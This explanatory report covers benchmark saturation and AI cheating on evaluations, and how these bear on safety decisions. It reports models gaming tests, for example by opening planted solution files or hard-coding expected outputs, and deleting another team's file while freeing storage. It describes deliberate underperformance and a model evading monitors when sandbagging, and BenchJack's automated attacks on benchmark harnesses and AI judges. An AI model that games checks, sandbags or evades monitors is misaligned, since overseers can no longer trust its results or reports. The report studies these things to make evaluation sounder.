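More recent tests suggest that developers have a lot of influence over how often their models cheat. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of its 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Chance could easily explain those differences, so there is no clear trend across the three OpenAI models. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%. AISI thinks cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models, not only on how capable they are.

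The security company Gray Swan measured much larger differences. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. The table shows nine of the models, with some figures from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
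| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest cheating rate, also has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with its company's own tools. Grok 4.7, which scored about 10% on that benchmark, cheated in about half of its runs. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than the older Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models all cheated far less than the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. These comparisons can't separate the effects of ability and training, but they count strongly against the idea that more capable models must cheat more.

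The small differences are much less certain than the large ones. Opus 5.5's confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%, so a single scenario could account for nearly all of a result like Opus 5.5's.

### How often a model cheats and how much it gains

Gray Swan's rates don't measure how much each model's benchmark scores are inflated, because its definition of cheating includes crossing boundaries in ways that may not raise a score. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

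A cheating rate counts runs in which a model did something improper, while inflation counts only the passes it would not have achieved honestly. When Opus 4.6 tried to obtain BrowseComp's answers, most of its attempts failed and so added nothing to its score. Opus 4.8 copied many repairs on SWE-Bench Pro, but it could have solved most of those items anyway.

A model can therefore cheat more often than another and gain less from it. For example, a model that can solve 90% of a benchmark on its own but copies the answers to 60% of all items, regardless of difficulty, would gain only 6 points. A second model that can solve 50% on its own and copies the answers to 40% of the items it can't solve would gain 20 points, even though it cheats on only 20% of the benchmark.

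Scores can also be inflated even when the cheating rate is zero. A model may recognise the right option without needing the question, or remember an answer from its training. Neither breaks a rule, so an inspection of the model's conduct would find nothing wrong.

An earlier version of *SpecBench* measured both quantities on 43 tasks in which agents had to speed up small programs for AI chips. It counted a result as reward hacking if the program ran faster by itself but didn't speed up the training of a whole AI model. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest hacking rate, 70.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest, 84.0%. Yet GPT-5.1-Codex had the larger average gap between apparent and real improvement, 0.96 compared with 0.70. The margins of error for the gaps overlap, and the definition of hacking includes honest improvements that didn't speed up training, but the example shows why one measure can't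 replace the other.

In the same experiment, the problem grew as the agents kept working. After 10 steps, the success rate was 26.4 percentage points higher on the isolated test than on the real task. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. The models were the same throughout, but repeated selection for a higher score had increasingly favoured changes that helped only on the isolated test.

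*SpecBench*'s compiler task has an extreme example of this selection. An agent first wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a program that just stored the expected results of the visible tests. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search procedure chose it over the compiler because of its higher visible score. The distortion began when the agent's real compiler passed only about half of the visible tests.

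### When a gain stops being informative

The formula for a score makes it possible to restate the claim about timing without mentioning how high the score is. A model fails an item only if it can neither solve it nor pass it by a shortcut, so its failure rate is:

1 − S = (1 − G)(1 − h)

When a new model replaces an old one, the failure rate is multiplied by two factors:

new failure rate / old failure rate = (1 − new G)/(1 − old G) × (1 − new h)/(1 − old h)

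A benchmark score can rise because of greater ability, shortcuts, or both. A gain is misleading if shortcuts account for most of it, and this can happen anywhere on the scale.

Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the open score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose from 76% to 91%. Greater ability removed about 25% of the failures, and exploits removed about half of the rest. At Poolside, exploits may account for the whole rise from about 44% to 64%.

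Broken items are the main reason closeness to the top still matters. If they limit honest scores on a benchmark to 84%, a model that improves from 80% to 82% has learned to solve half of the solvable items it was failing, which is a big achievement. But its failure rate has fallen only from 20% to 18%, so a model with no new ability could match the gain by using shortcuts on 10% of its failures. Without broken items, solving half of the remaining items would raise the score from 80% to 90%, and a model would need shortcuts on half of its failures to match that. The relevant distance is therefore to the highest score attainable honestly, which may be well below 100%.

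Score differences between two models, or two versions of one model, stop tracking ability when shortcut use changes faster than honest failures fall. This becomes likely once a model can access answers or scoring files and its training or selection has rewarded using them, or once broken items block most of the remaining honest progress. An old public benchmark with high scores is more likely to meet these conditions, but a new one can meet them when scores are only 40%, and a well-sealed one with sound items may not meet them even at 95%.

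## Can a benchmark be kept informative for longer?

Most benchmarks are released with shortcuts that models can exploit, broken items, or both. Evaluators can look for these flaws before testing models, block or forbid the shortcuts, search the logs for cheating afterwards, or replace the benchmark altogether. Each remedy fixes a different fault, and some take much less work than others.

### Attacking a benchmark before release

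*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent studies how the harness runs and scores a model, looks for known kinds of flaw, and then tries to build an exploit that earns the highest possible score without solving any tasks. The exploit has to work in an ordinary run, using only the information and actions available to a model during the test.

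The team sorted the flaws behind past incidents into eight kinds. Several come from poor separation between the agent and the scoring. The two may share an environment, the agent may have permissions it doesn't need, or the scorer may run the agent's code or rely on results that the agent can change. In other cases, the agent can access the answers or manipulate an AI judge, or the scoring matches text too loosely or has gaps in its logic.

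BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. Its exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of them. Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how exploitable a benchmark is, because a single flaw in the harness can matter more than a hundred faulty tasks.

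These scores are what a determined attacker could gain, and models in ordinary runs may gain far less. BenchJack could get nearly full marks on SWE-Bench Pro without solving any tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on the same benchmark when Cursor sealed the harness.

Fixing the flaws was harder than finding them. Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent fix each benchmark, then ran BenchJack again. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones. Only four of the repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. The benchmarks that were hard to repair had flaws in their basic design, such as running the agent and the evaluator in the same process.

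The team continued with AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro, the four benchmarks that were more secure. After three rounds of attack and repair, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen from nearly 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Other benchmarks would probably improve less, because these four had already responded well to one repair. Zero means only that BenchJack found no more exploitable tasks. Claude Code both attacked and repaired the benchmarks, so it may have missed the same flaws in both roles.

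An audit like this takes little effort compared with writing new tasks. The team also published a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark makers, but someone has to work through it again after every revision, so they automated the process. A design flaw that an audit finds after release is more disruptive, because the makers have to rebuild the harness and scores from the old one are no longer comparable.

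Closing loopholes doesn't mend broken items, though, and SWE-Bench Pro has many of those.

### What sealing the harness removes

Sealing the harness, which cut some models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro by 14 to 21 points, does not stop a model from using answers it memorised in training. To keep answers out of training data, OpenAI advises benchmark makers to password-protect published items, and developers to filter their data for canary strings, distinctive markers that identify benchmark text. Both precautions depend on developers' cooperation, and neither helps with a model that has already seen the answers.

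Cutting off internet access during a test can also remove tools that are part of the ability being tested. A model can still attempt a self-contained mathematics problem offline, but it can't search the web, which is what BrowseComp is meant to test. Coding falls between these cases because programmers read documentation and install packages. A complete ban makes the work less realistic, while any remaining access may lead the model to the answers.

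When a model scores lower in a sealed harness, the drop reflects the loss of both exploits and legitimate help. Evaluators could separate the two by also testing the model, with and without the seal, on similar tasks that have no published solution. If sealing lowers the score by 14 points on the public tasks and by 2 on the new ones, about 12 of the 14 points probably came from finding published answers.

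Datacurve, a company that supplies coding data, commissioned 113 original tasks for its benchmark DeepSWE instead of taking them from accepted pull requests, according to AI Engineer. Most projects contribute only one task, so familiarity with a few well-known projects helps less. New tasks protect against copying and memorisation until their solutions appear online.

### Telling models not to cheat

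Telling a model not to exploit a benchmark takes almost no effort. METR's small test on o3 found no clear benefit, but larger studies have since found that the effect depends on the model and on how precisely the instruction describes the exploit.

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents tables of data and asked them to write programs that predict one of the values. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test but failed on a hidden one. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up each one's past average instead of learning a general rule. In another, the labels were coin flips, and an honest agent could only report that there was nothing to learn.

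Two AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Half of the runs had included a warning against shortcuts of this kind:

| Model | Hacking rate without the warning | Hacking rate with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
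| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All seven | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The warning lowered the rate by 6.2 points on average (95% confidence interval 3.0–9.5). Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, and the other six models' rates fell by only about 3 points on average. Kimi K2.5's low rate is misleading because the model logged no experiments in more than half of its runs.

In runs that both judges called reward hacking, six of the seven models showed some awareness of the problem with the shortcut at least 88% of the time. Asking the agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made almost no difference. They hacked in 40 of 71 runs with this request and 35 of 63 without it.

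The high rate may depend partly on what counts as cheating. A returning customer's past average is a good predictor in ordinary forecasting, and it fails here only because the hidden test contains new customers. Agents used that shortcut in 82.5% of runs, whereas the judges found reward hacking in only 16.3% of runs on the coin flips. But the warning mentioned this kind of overlap, so ambiguity is a weaker explanation for runs that included the warning.

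*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measured cheating without relying on judges. The researchers added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and a monitor recorded every time an agent opened those files. Five models attempted every task under five sets of instructions. The 2,225 runs cost about $2,500.

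With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of its runs. A general request to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and a warning about a possible information leak reduced it to 5.7%. When the instruction prohibited opening files with solutions or tests, Sol never opened them. The general request reduced GLM-5.2's rate from 44.9% to 25.0%.

Instructions were much less effective with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its rate of opening the files rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general request, but each condition had fewer than 90 runs, so the increase could be due to chance. When the instruction named the forbidden folder, Gemini still opened the files in 16.3% of its runs.

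Instructions not to cheat work best when they describe the specific exploit, but an evaluator who knows enough to describe an exploit can often remove it instead. Roth and colleagues therefore consider a general request not to cheat the most realistic case. Terminal-Bench 3 already instructs agents not to cheat or use solutions from the internet.

The monitor detects only the planted exploits, so the true rates may be higher. But opening the files is not always deceptive. On one task, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained the reference solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without it. A benchmark that records only whether the tests passed would not record that admission.

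Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on two older tests of cheating. Each model exploited 78–100% of the tasks on *ImpossibleBench* but at most 2% on *EvilGenie*. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted files but least often on *ImpossibleBench*.

### Finding the exploits afterwards

Evaluators can also let models run freely and inspect the results. GSO, a benchmark in which models try to make real software run faster, uses an automatic detector for this. A patch passes GSO's tests if the program still works correctly and gains at least 95% as much speed as it did from an expert programmer's patch. Some models passed by deleting features the tests didn't check, or by making the program faster only on the inputs the tests used.

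For each patch that passes, the detector gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a short guide to telling real improvements from gaming. GPT-5 judges the patch several times, and the detector uses the majority verdict.

On average, the detector classified 30% of all attempts as exploits. Exploits that also passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts. The speed requirement eliminated most of these, leaving between 1% and 5%. Most of the exploits were too crude to match an expert's work, so a demanding standard for honest success excluded most of them even without the detector.

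Penalising the remaining exploits still moved o3 from second place to sixth on the GSO leaderboard, and Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth. When scores are low, a few points can be a large share of a model's passes.

It is harder to establish how often such a detector is wrong. GSO's makers tuned theirs by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand, which can reveal false alarms but not exploits the detector missed.

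False alarms matter more when exploits are rare. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 passing patches are exploits, and that a detector catches 90% of exploits but also flags 5% of legitimate patches. It will correctly flag 27 patches and wrongly flag about 48, so nearly two thirds of its flags will be false alarms, and someone will have to read all 75 flagged patches.

The judges in Prasad and colleagues' study seem more reliable than that. Two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third from a different company agreed with each of them at least as often, to within a tenth of a percentage point. But the judges could see each program's score on the hidden test, a strong clue that most benchmarks don't provide. The first two also disagreed more on the coin-flip task, where one flagged 11.7% of runs and the other 21.0%.

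Evaluators who detect exploits still have to decide how to score the flagged runs. Counting them all as failures can underestimate a model. Evaluators can instead rerun those tasks with the exploit blocked, but that requires a sealed harness as well as a detector.

### What happened to SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI chose to replace the benchmark in February 2026, when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. It acknowledged that Pro was "not perfect". OpenAI's checks had found some contamination in Pro too, but the cases were rarer and less serious than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. The Center for AI Safety also switched its public dashboard to Pro, expecting it to give a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

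But Pro's extra headroom didn't last. In eight months, as OpenAI later reported, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

Datacurve published an audit of Pro's scoring in May 2026. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random from Pro and 30 from its own DeepSWE, then ran ten combinations of model and settings three times on each task. It asked an AI judge whether each patch solved the problem. Pro's tests had accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

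If those error rates applied to every model, a model that really solved a share p of the tasks would have an expected score of:

Pro score = 0.76p + 0.085(1 − p) = 0.085 + 0.675p

A model that solved 20% of the tasks would score 22%, but one that solved all of them would score only 76%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out for weak models, but rejected correct patches dominate as models improve, so the same scoring faults distort results much more near the top than at launch.

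The leading models have nevertheless scored above 76%, so the error rates can't be the same for every model. Some models may have copied or memorized what the tests require, or the 30 sampled tasks may be worse than the rest. Datacurve also had a stake in the comparison because it makes the rival benchmark.

OpenAI's own audit followed in July. An automatic filter flagged 286 of Pro's 731 public items as possibly broken. Investigator agents then examined these in the original software environment, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged item. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken items (27.4% of all 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI based its estimate of about 30% on these results. Neither group reviewed the other 445 items, so the true figure could be higher.

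The largest disagreement was over tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the review with agents found it in 4.1%. Other faults were very small. The Decoder describes an item whose instructions called for one space while the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. This time it didn't name a replacement and instead asked researchers to build new benchmarks with experienced software developers. Repaired versions of Pro are still in use, but so many items have changed that scores on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, for example, aren't directly comparable with scores on the original.

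SWE-bench Pro was informative only briefly, which suggests that replacing a benchmark restarts the cycle if the new one is built in the same way. It has harder tasks and rewritten descriptions, but its tests still come from old pull requests, as SWE-bench's do. The harder tasks gave scores room to rise again, but the tests remained a source of broken items.

Checking also took a lot of labour. Reviewing each flagged item five times meant 1,430 reviews, not counting any discussion of disagreements. OpenAI expects such audits to become easier because capable models can now inspect tests and failed attempts in much more detail.

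### Asking whether a professional would accept the work

Some benchmark makers have changed what earns a point instead of making the same kind of task harder. METR found that maintainers would reject many patches that pass SWE-bench, so a benchmark could instead score whether a maintainer would accept the work.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to stay informative for longer. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 open-source projects, along with the criteria for judging a patch (Lu, Pan et al., 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some criteria are blockers, meaning that failing one would stop the maintainer from accepting the change. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on a weighted list that also includes qualities such as readability.

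Several of the scoring methods address faults in SWE-bench. An AI model can adapt the hidden tests to the names a patch uses, so a correct patch need not fail because a function has a different name. The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem. Other checks reject patches that change unrelated parts of the program.

Before a FrontierCode task is released, its author checks whether the scoring accepts a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and whether it rejects a valid solution that differs from the original. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's scoring accepts wrong solutions at an 81% lower rate than SWE-Bench Pro's.

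One of their examples shows how much the scoring depends on professional taste. The task was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For longer warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program printed the same text, but the patch failed a blocker because a later change to the function could split the warnings in two.

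On SWE-bench, a test that rejected a working patch for this reason would probably count as too narrow. FrontierCode treats it as a fair test of whether a model understands what the maintainer wants. Both views are defensible, but the two benchmarks measure different abilities, and a low FrontierCode score doesn't mean that a model's programs don't work.

In June 2026, the best model, Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks but only 13.4% on the hardest 50. By October, Cognition had a new version. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and the criteria are stricter. It published scores for six models on both versions:

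| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

On version 1.1, only 7.6 points separated the best of these models from the worst, even though the top score was far below 100%. On version 2.0, the difference is 21.6 points. The new version lowered the scores and also spread them out, which should make these models much easier to tell apart. SWE-2 fell from third place to last, while the other five stayed in the same order. Its developers may have tuned it for tasks like the old ones, or it may be weaker at the larger changes that the new version requires.

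In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in its comparison. In theory, that leaves plenty of room for improvement, but nobody outside Cognition can easily check how many of the remaining points a model could earn, because Cognition kept the original FrontierCode tasks private to avoid contamination. Keeping tasks private also makes mistakes in them harder to find. Datacurve and OpenAI could find Pro's faults because its tasks were public.

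FrontierCode also relies on an AI judge for some criteria, and BenchJack's eight kinds of flaw include judges that an agent can manipulate. People are harder to fool but slower and more expensive. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of FrontierCode's original tasks, or over 6,000 hours in total, about three years of full-time work for one person.

Another way to use professional judgement is to enter AI systems in assessments that people already run. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests doing the same with conference prizes, law reviews and short-story contests. Evaluators would benefit from standards a profession has developed over decades, but these events are infrequent and each produces only a few results.

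### Problems that nobody has solved

A benchmark can also use problems that nobody has solved yet. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a computer program can check. While a problem remains open, a model can't have memorised the answer or find it online. A correct solution is also valuable in itself, whether or not the score reflects some wider ability.

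To qualify, a problem must have a solution that a program can check. A program can quickly check whether a proposed object has some rare property, but it can't check an ordinary written proof so easily. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham, who reviews the problems, says the hardest part is thinking of ones that are unsolved, interesting and checkable. Each contributor also has to write the checking program, and a mistake in it could let a wrong solution pass.

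Results on open problems are also hard to put on a scale. Epoch AI acknowledges that a simple accuracy score may not suit such problems and proposes treating each one as a case study. If models solve none of them, the scores don't show which model came closest. Once a model solves one, that problem is no longer open, and later models can look up or memorise the solution.

Optimisation tasks, where the goal is the fastest program or the best result within some limit, give a more continuous measure. Models can keep improving on them after passing the human record, but they can also still take shortcuts. In PostTrainBench, one of Epoch AI's examples, agents often did well by training a small model to copy a stronger one.

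In December 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released FrontierCS 2, which uses published research as the standard to beat. Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that the benchmark's makers removed the main contribution from the code of 48 computer science papers. An agent has five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that outperforms the original.

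In the first published results, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra, in fifth place, succeeded on 22. These starting scores aren't low, even though the benchmark aims above published human work. The small number of tasks also makes comparisons between models imprecise. If the tasks are independent, the gap between these two models is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so the benchmark can't yet separate the top five with any confidence.

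### Are new benchmarks worth the cost?

Benchmarks now cost more to build and often last only months. In a May 2026 Epoch AI podcast, host Anson Ho put the pessimistic case to Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who develops benchmarks at Epoch. He asked whether researchers can really keep replacing benchmarks that cost millions of dollars and that models nearly solve within a year or two.

Adamczewski replied that the benefits are rising too. As AI becomes more powerful, knowing what it can do matters more, and if every other benchmark were saturated, the one team with an unsaturated benchmark would have something extremely valuable. Burnham suggested comparing the cost with AI companies' revenue. He also pointed to GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions released at the end of 2023. It was expensive to make, but by his estimate it lasted about two years, even though a new generation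 of reasoning models arrived during that time.

Ho's next objection was that building a benchmark takes time, which money can't entirely solve. If a benchmark takes six months to build, models may have mastered it before it is ready. In the summer of 2026, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by about 1.5 units a month on the Rasch scale. At that pace, a benchmark on which the best model scored 5% when work began would open six months later with a top score of 99.8%.

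Adamczewski guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI tools roughly double the speed of his own work on benchmarks. If that cut the six months to three, the same benchmark would open at about 83%. ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case, and most benchmark makers have more time, but a team that makes its benchmark only slightly too hard for the best current model still takes a considerable risk.

Burnham suggested that a team start small by publishing a few difficult tasks early, seeing how models do, and abandoning the project if the models succeed. He added that even a benchmark that models have solved by its release day is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a measurement. Such a benchmark does show whether models can do the tasks, but it can't show which of the top models is best or how fast they are still improving.

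Adamczewski prefers tasks whose difficulty can grow without a new design. In his benchmark MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy whose code it can't read. The same format works for programs of ten lines or ten million. But models had mastered many of the early tasks by the time of the podcast, and he expected them to manage programs of around 100,000 lines given enough computing time.

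Larger tasks also give agents more reason to cheat, as Claude Opus 4.6 often tried to do on an early version of MirrorCode. The makers of a benchmark that stays difficult for longer therefore have to pay for a more secure harness as well as the larger tasks.

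## What can a saturated test support when a safety decision depends on it?

Building a harder benchmark takes months, and AI companies can't always wait for one before they release a model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model needs stronger safeguards once a dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, reaches a certain level. The companies have to judge each new model with the tests they have, even if it gets nearly full marks on them.

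### Ruling an ability out is easier than ruling it in

Evaluators can rarely measure a dangerous ability directly, so they test skills that it requires. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, its February report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a test for one of the company's thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The test consists of research tasks, some scaled down from Anthropic's own past projects. A model that fails most of them could not do the researcher's job, so a score below 0.6 rules the ability out. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, so Anthropic had to look more closely. A score above 0.6 doesn't show that a model can do the job, because the job also takes skills that the tasks don't cover.

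A test like this loses its value as harmless models begin to pass it. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model has the dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability passes the test 95% of the time. What they should conclude from a result depends on how often models without the ability pass:

| Models without the ability that pass | Chance of the ability after a fail | Chance of the ability after a pass |
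|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 83% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 32% |
| 90% | 11% | 21% |

When 90% of harmless models pass the test, a pass barely changes the original estimate of a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. A fail would still be some evidence that the model is harmless, but few models fail.

A perfect score puts no upper limit on a model's ability. If an AI model passes 40 equally hard tasks out of 40, the Rasch model implies with 95% confidence that the AI model's ability is at least 2.5 units above the tasks' difficulty, but it could be 3 units above or 10. On hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark, three successive Anthropic models averaged 60%, 79% and 93%. The gain fell from 19 points to 14, but on the Rasch scale it rose from about 0.9 units to 1.3. Another gain of 1.3 units would add only 5 points to the score.

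A low score rules out an ability only if the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. Anthropic used a model to search a random sample of 1,000 Opus 4.6 test transcripts for deliberate underperformance or refusals. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was unlikely to underperform deliberately without mentioning it in its written reasoning. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz doubts that this will stay true of later models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports his doubt, because when testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors noticing.

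Broken items can also make a low score falsely reassuring. For an earlier warning level, Anthropic uses 45 hard items from SWE-bench Verified and checks whether a model solves more than half. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average, just under half. If five of the items were broken and Opus 4.6 had failed all five, it would have solved 53% of the 40 sound ones. Anthropic had selected items it considered valid, but OpenAI's audit of Verified found many flaws that earlier screening had missed.

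### When the exploit is the dangerous skill

Getting around the intended problem on a hacking test may itself be hacking, whereas a copied answer on a coding benchmark reveals little about programming skill. OpenAI found two such cases when it tested GPT-5.3-Codex in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In both, the model used secrets that the test's logging system had exposed by mistake. After OpenAI fixed the fault, the model solved one scenario as intended and failed the other. Counting both exploits as successes would have overstated the model's ability to solve the second scenario's intended problem, but ignoring them would have missed a skill that real attackers use.

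The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a more extreme case. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the models used at least three previously unknown security flaws to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. An evaluator who only marked such a run as a failure would record a lack of ability, even though the models had shown a dangerous ability.

### Two decisions in February 2026

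OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February as the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. A model at that level can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws. OpenAI studied past attacks that did severe harm and found that each had required finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It set a test and a threshold for each skill.

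GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considered passing necessary but not sufficient for the High level, partly because its simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and disrupt an attack. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the safeguards anyway. Fortune (2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman calling GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", which makes a precautionary classification sound like a measured result. *Model Evaluation*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model, describes the classification as conservative. The model did well on Irregular's individual tasks but completed none of its multi-stage scenarios.

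The new model may have met one of the thresholds by chance. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had not been consistent enough for High. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI uses to measure consistency, it scored 87% and the new model scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so even if all 102 runs were independent, the gap would be only 0.7 times its standard error. The evidence from the cyber ranges was stronger, since the new model solved 12 of 15 scenarios and the old one solved 8.

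Anthropic faced the same difficulty in assessing Opus 4.6's ability to do AI research. The model had saturated most of the automated tests, and Anthropic no longer considered them useful for ruling out that ability. In one task, Opus 4.6 made a program run 427 times faster with an experimental harness. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work.

Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether better tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't answered "unlikely", some of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent. They had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, so Anthropic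 reported the result as 0 of 16.

The survey is weak evidence. Anthropic had a good reason to check the five answers, but it describes no similar follow-up with the other eleven, and rechecking only the worrying answers can lower the count but not raise it. Even if the sample were random, a result of 0 of 16 would be compatible with 17% of all technical staff believing the model could replace a researcher.

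Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but acknowledged that it was in a "gray zone". It also prepared a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Anthropic's policy requires such a report for models that cross the threshold, along with a security standard that Opus 4.6 already met. OpenAI gave its model the higher classification without proof, while Anthropic withheld the classification but adopted much the same safeguards.

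### Comparing each model with the last

Later in 2026, Anthropic often judged a new model by comparing it with one it had already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, concludes that Opus 4.8 does not advance beyond the company's most capable model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, finds that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

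This saves a lot of repeated work, but any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the new one. The reference point was also uncertain. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, fell below Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. Saturated tests are also poor evidence that two models are equal.

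### How METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had even weaker evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, because it considered none of its three time-horizon estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and that its capability for AI self-improvement was below Critical, the level above High in OpenAI's framework.

METR relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This may be enough to rule out an ability far beyond the current frontier, but not if the threshold were close. The evidence is also limited because OpenAI supplied the scores and a trend can't show whether a particular model departs from it.

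OpenAI also gave METR access to Sol's unedited reasoning and told it about incidents in which the model had misbehaved. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such open cheating and concealment, because OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR would worry more if future models showed far fewer problems, since they might have learned to hide them. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, which limited METR's independence. METR says the approval requirement changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

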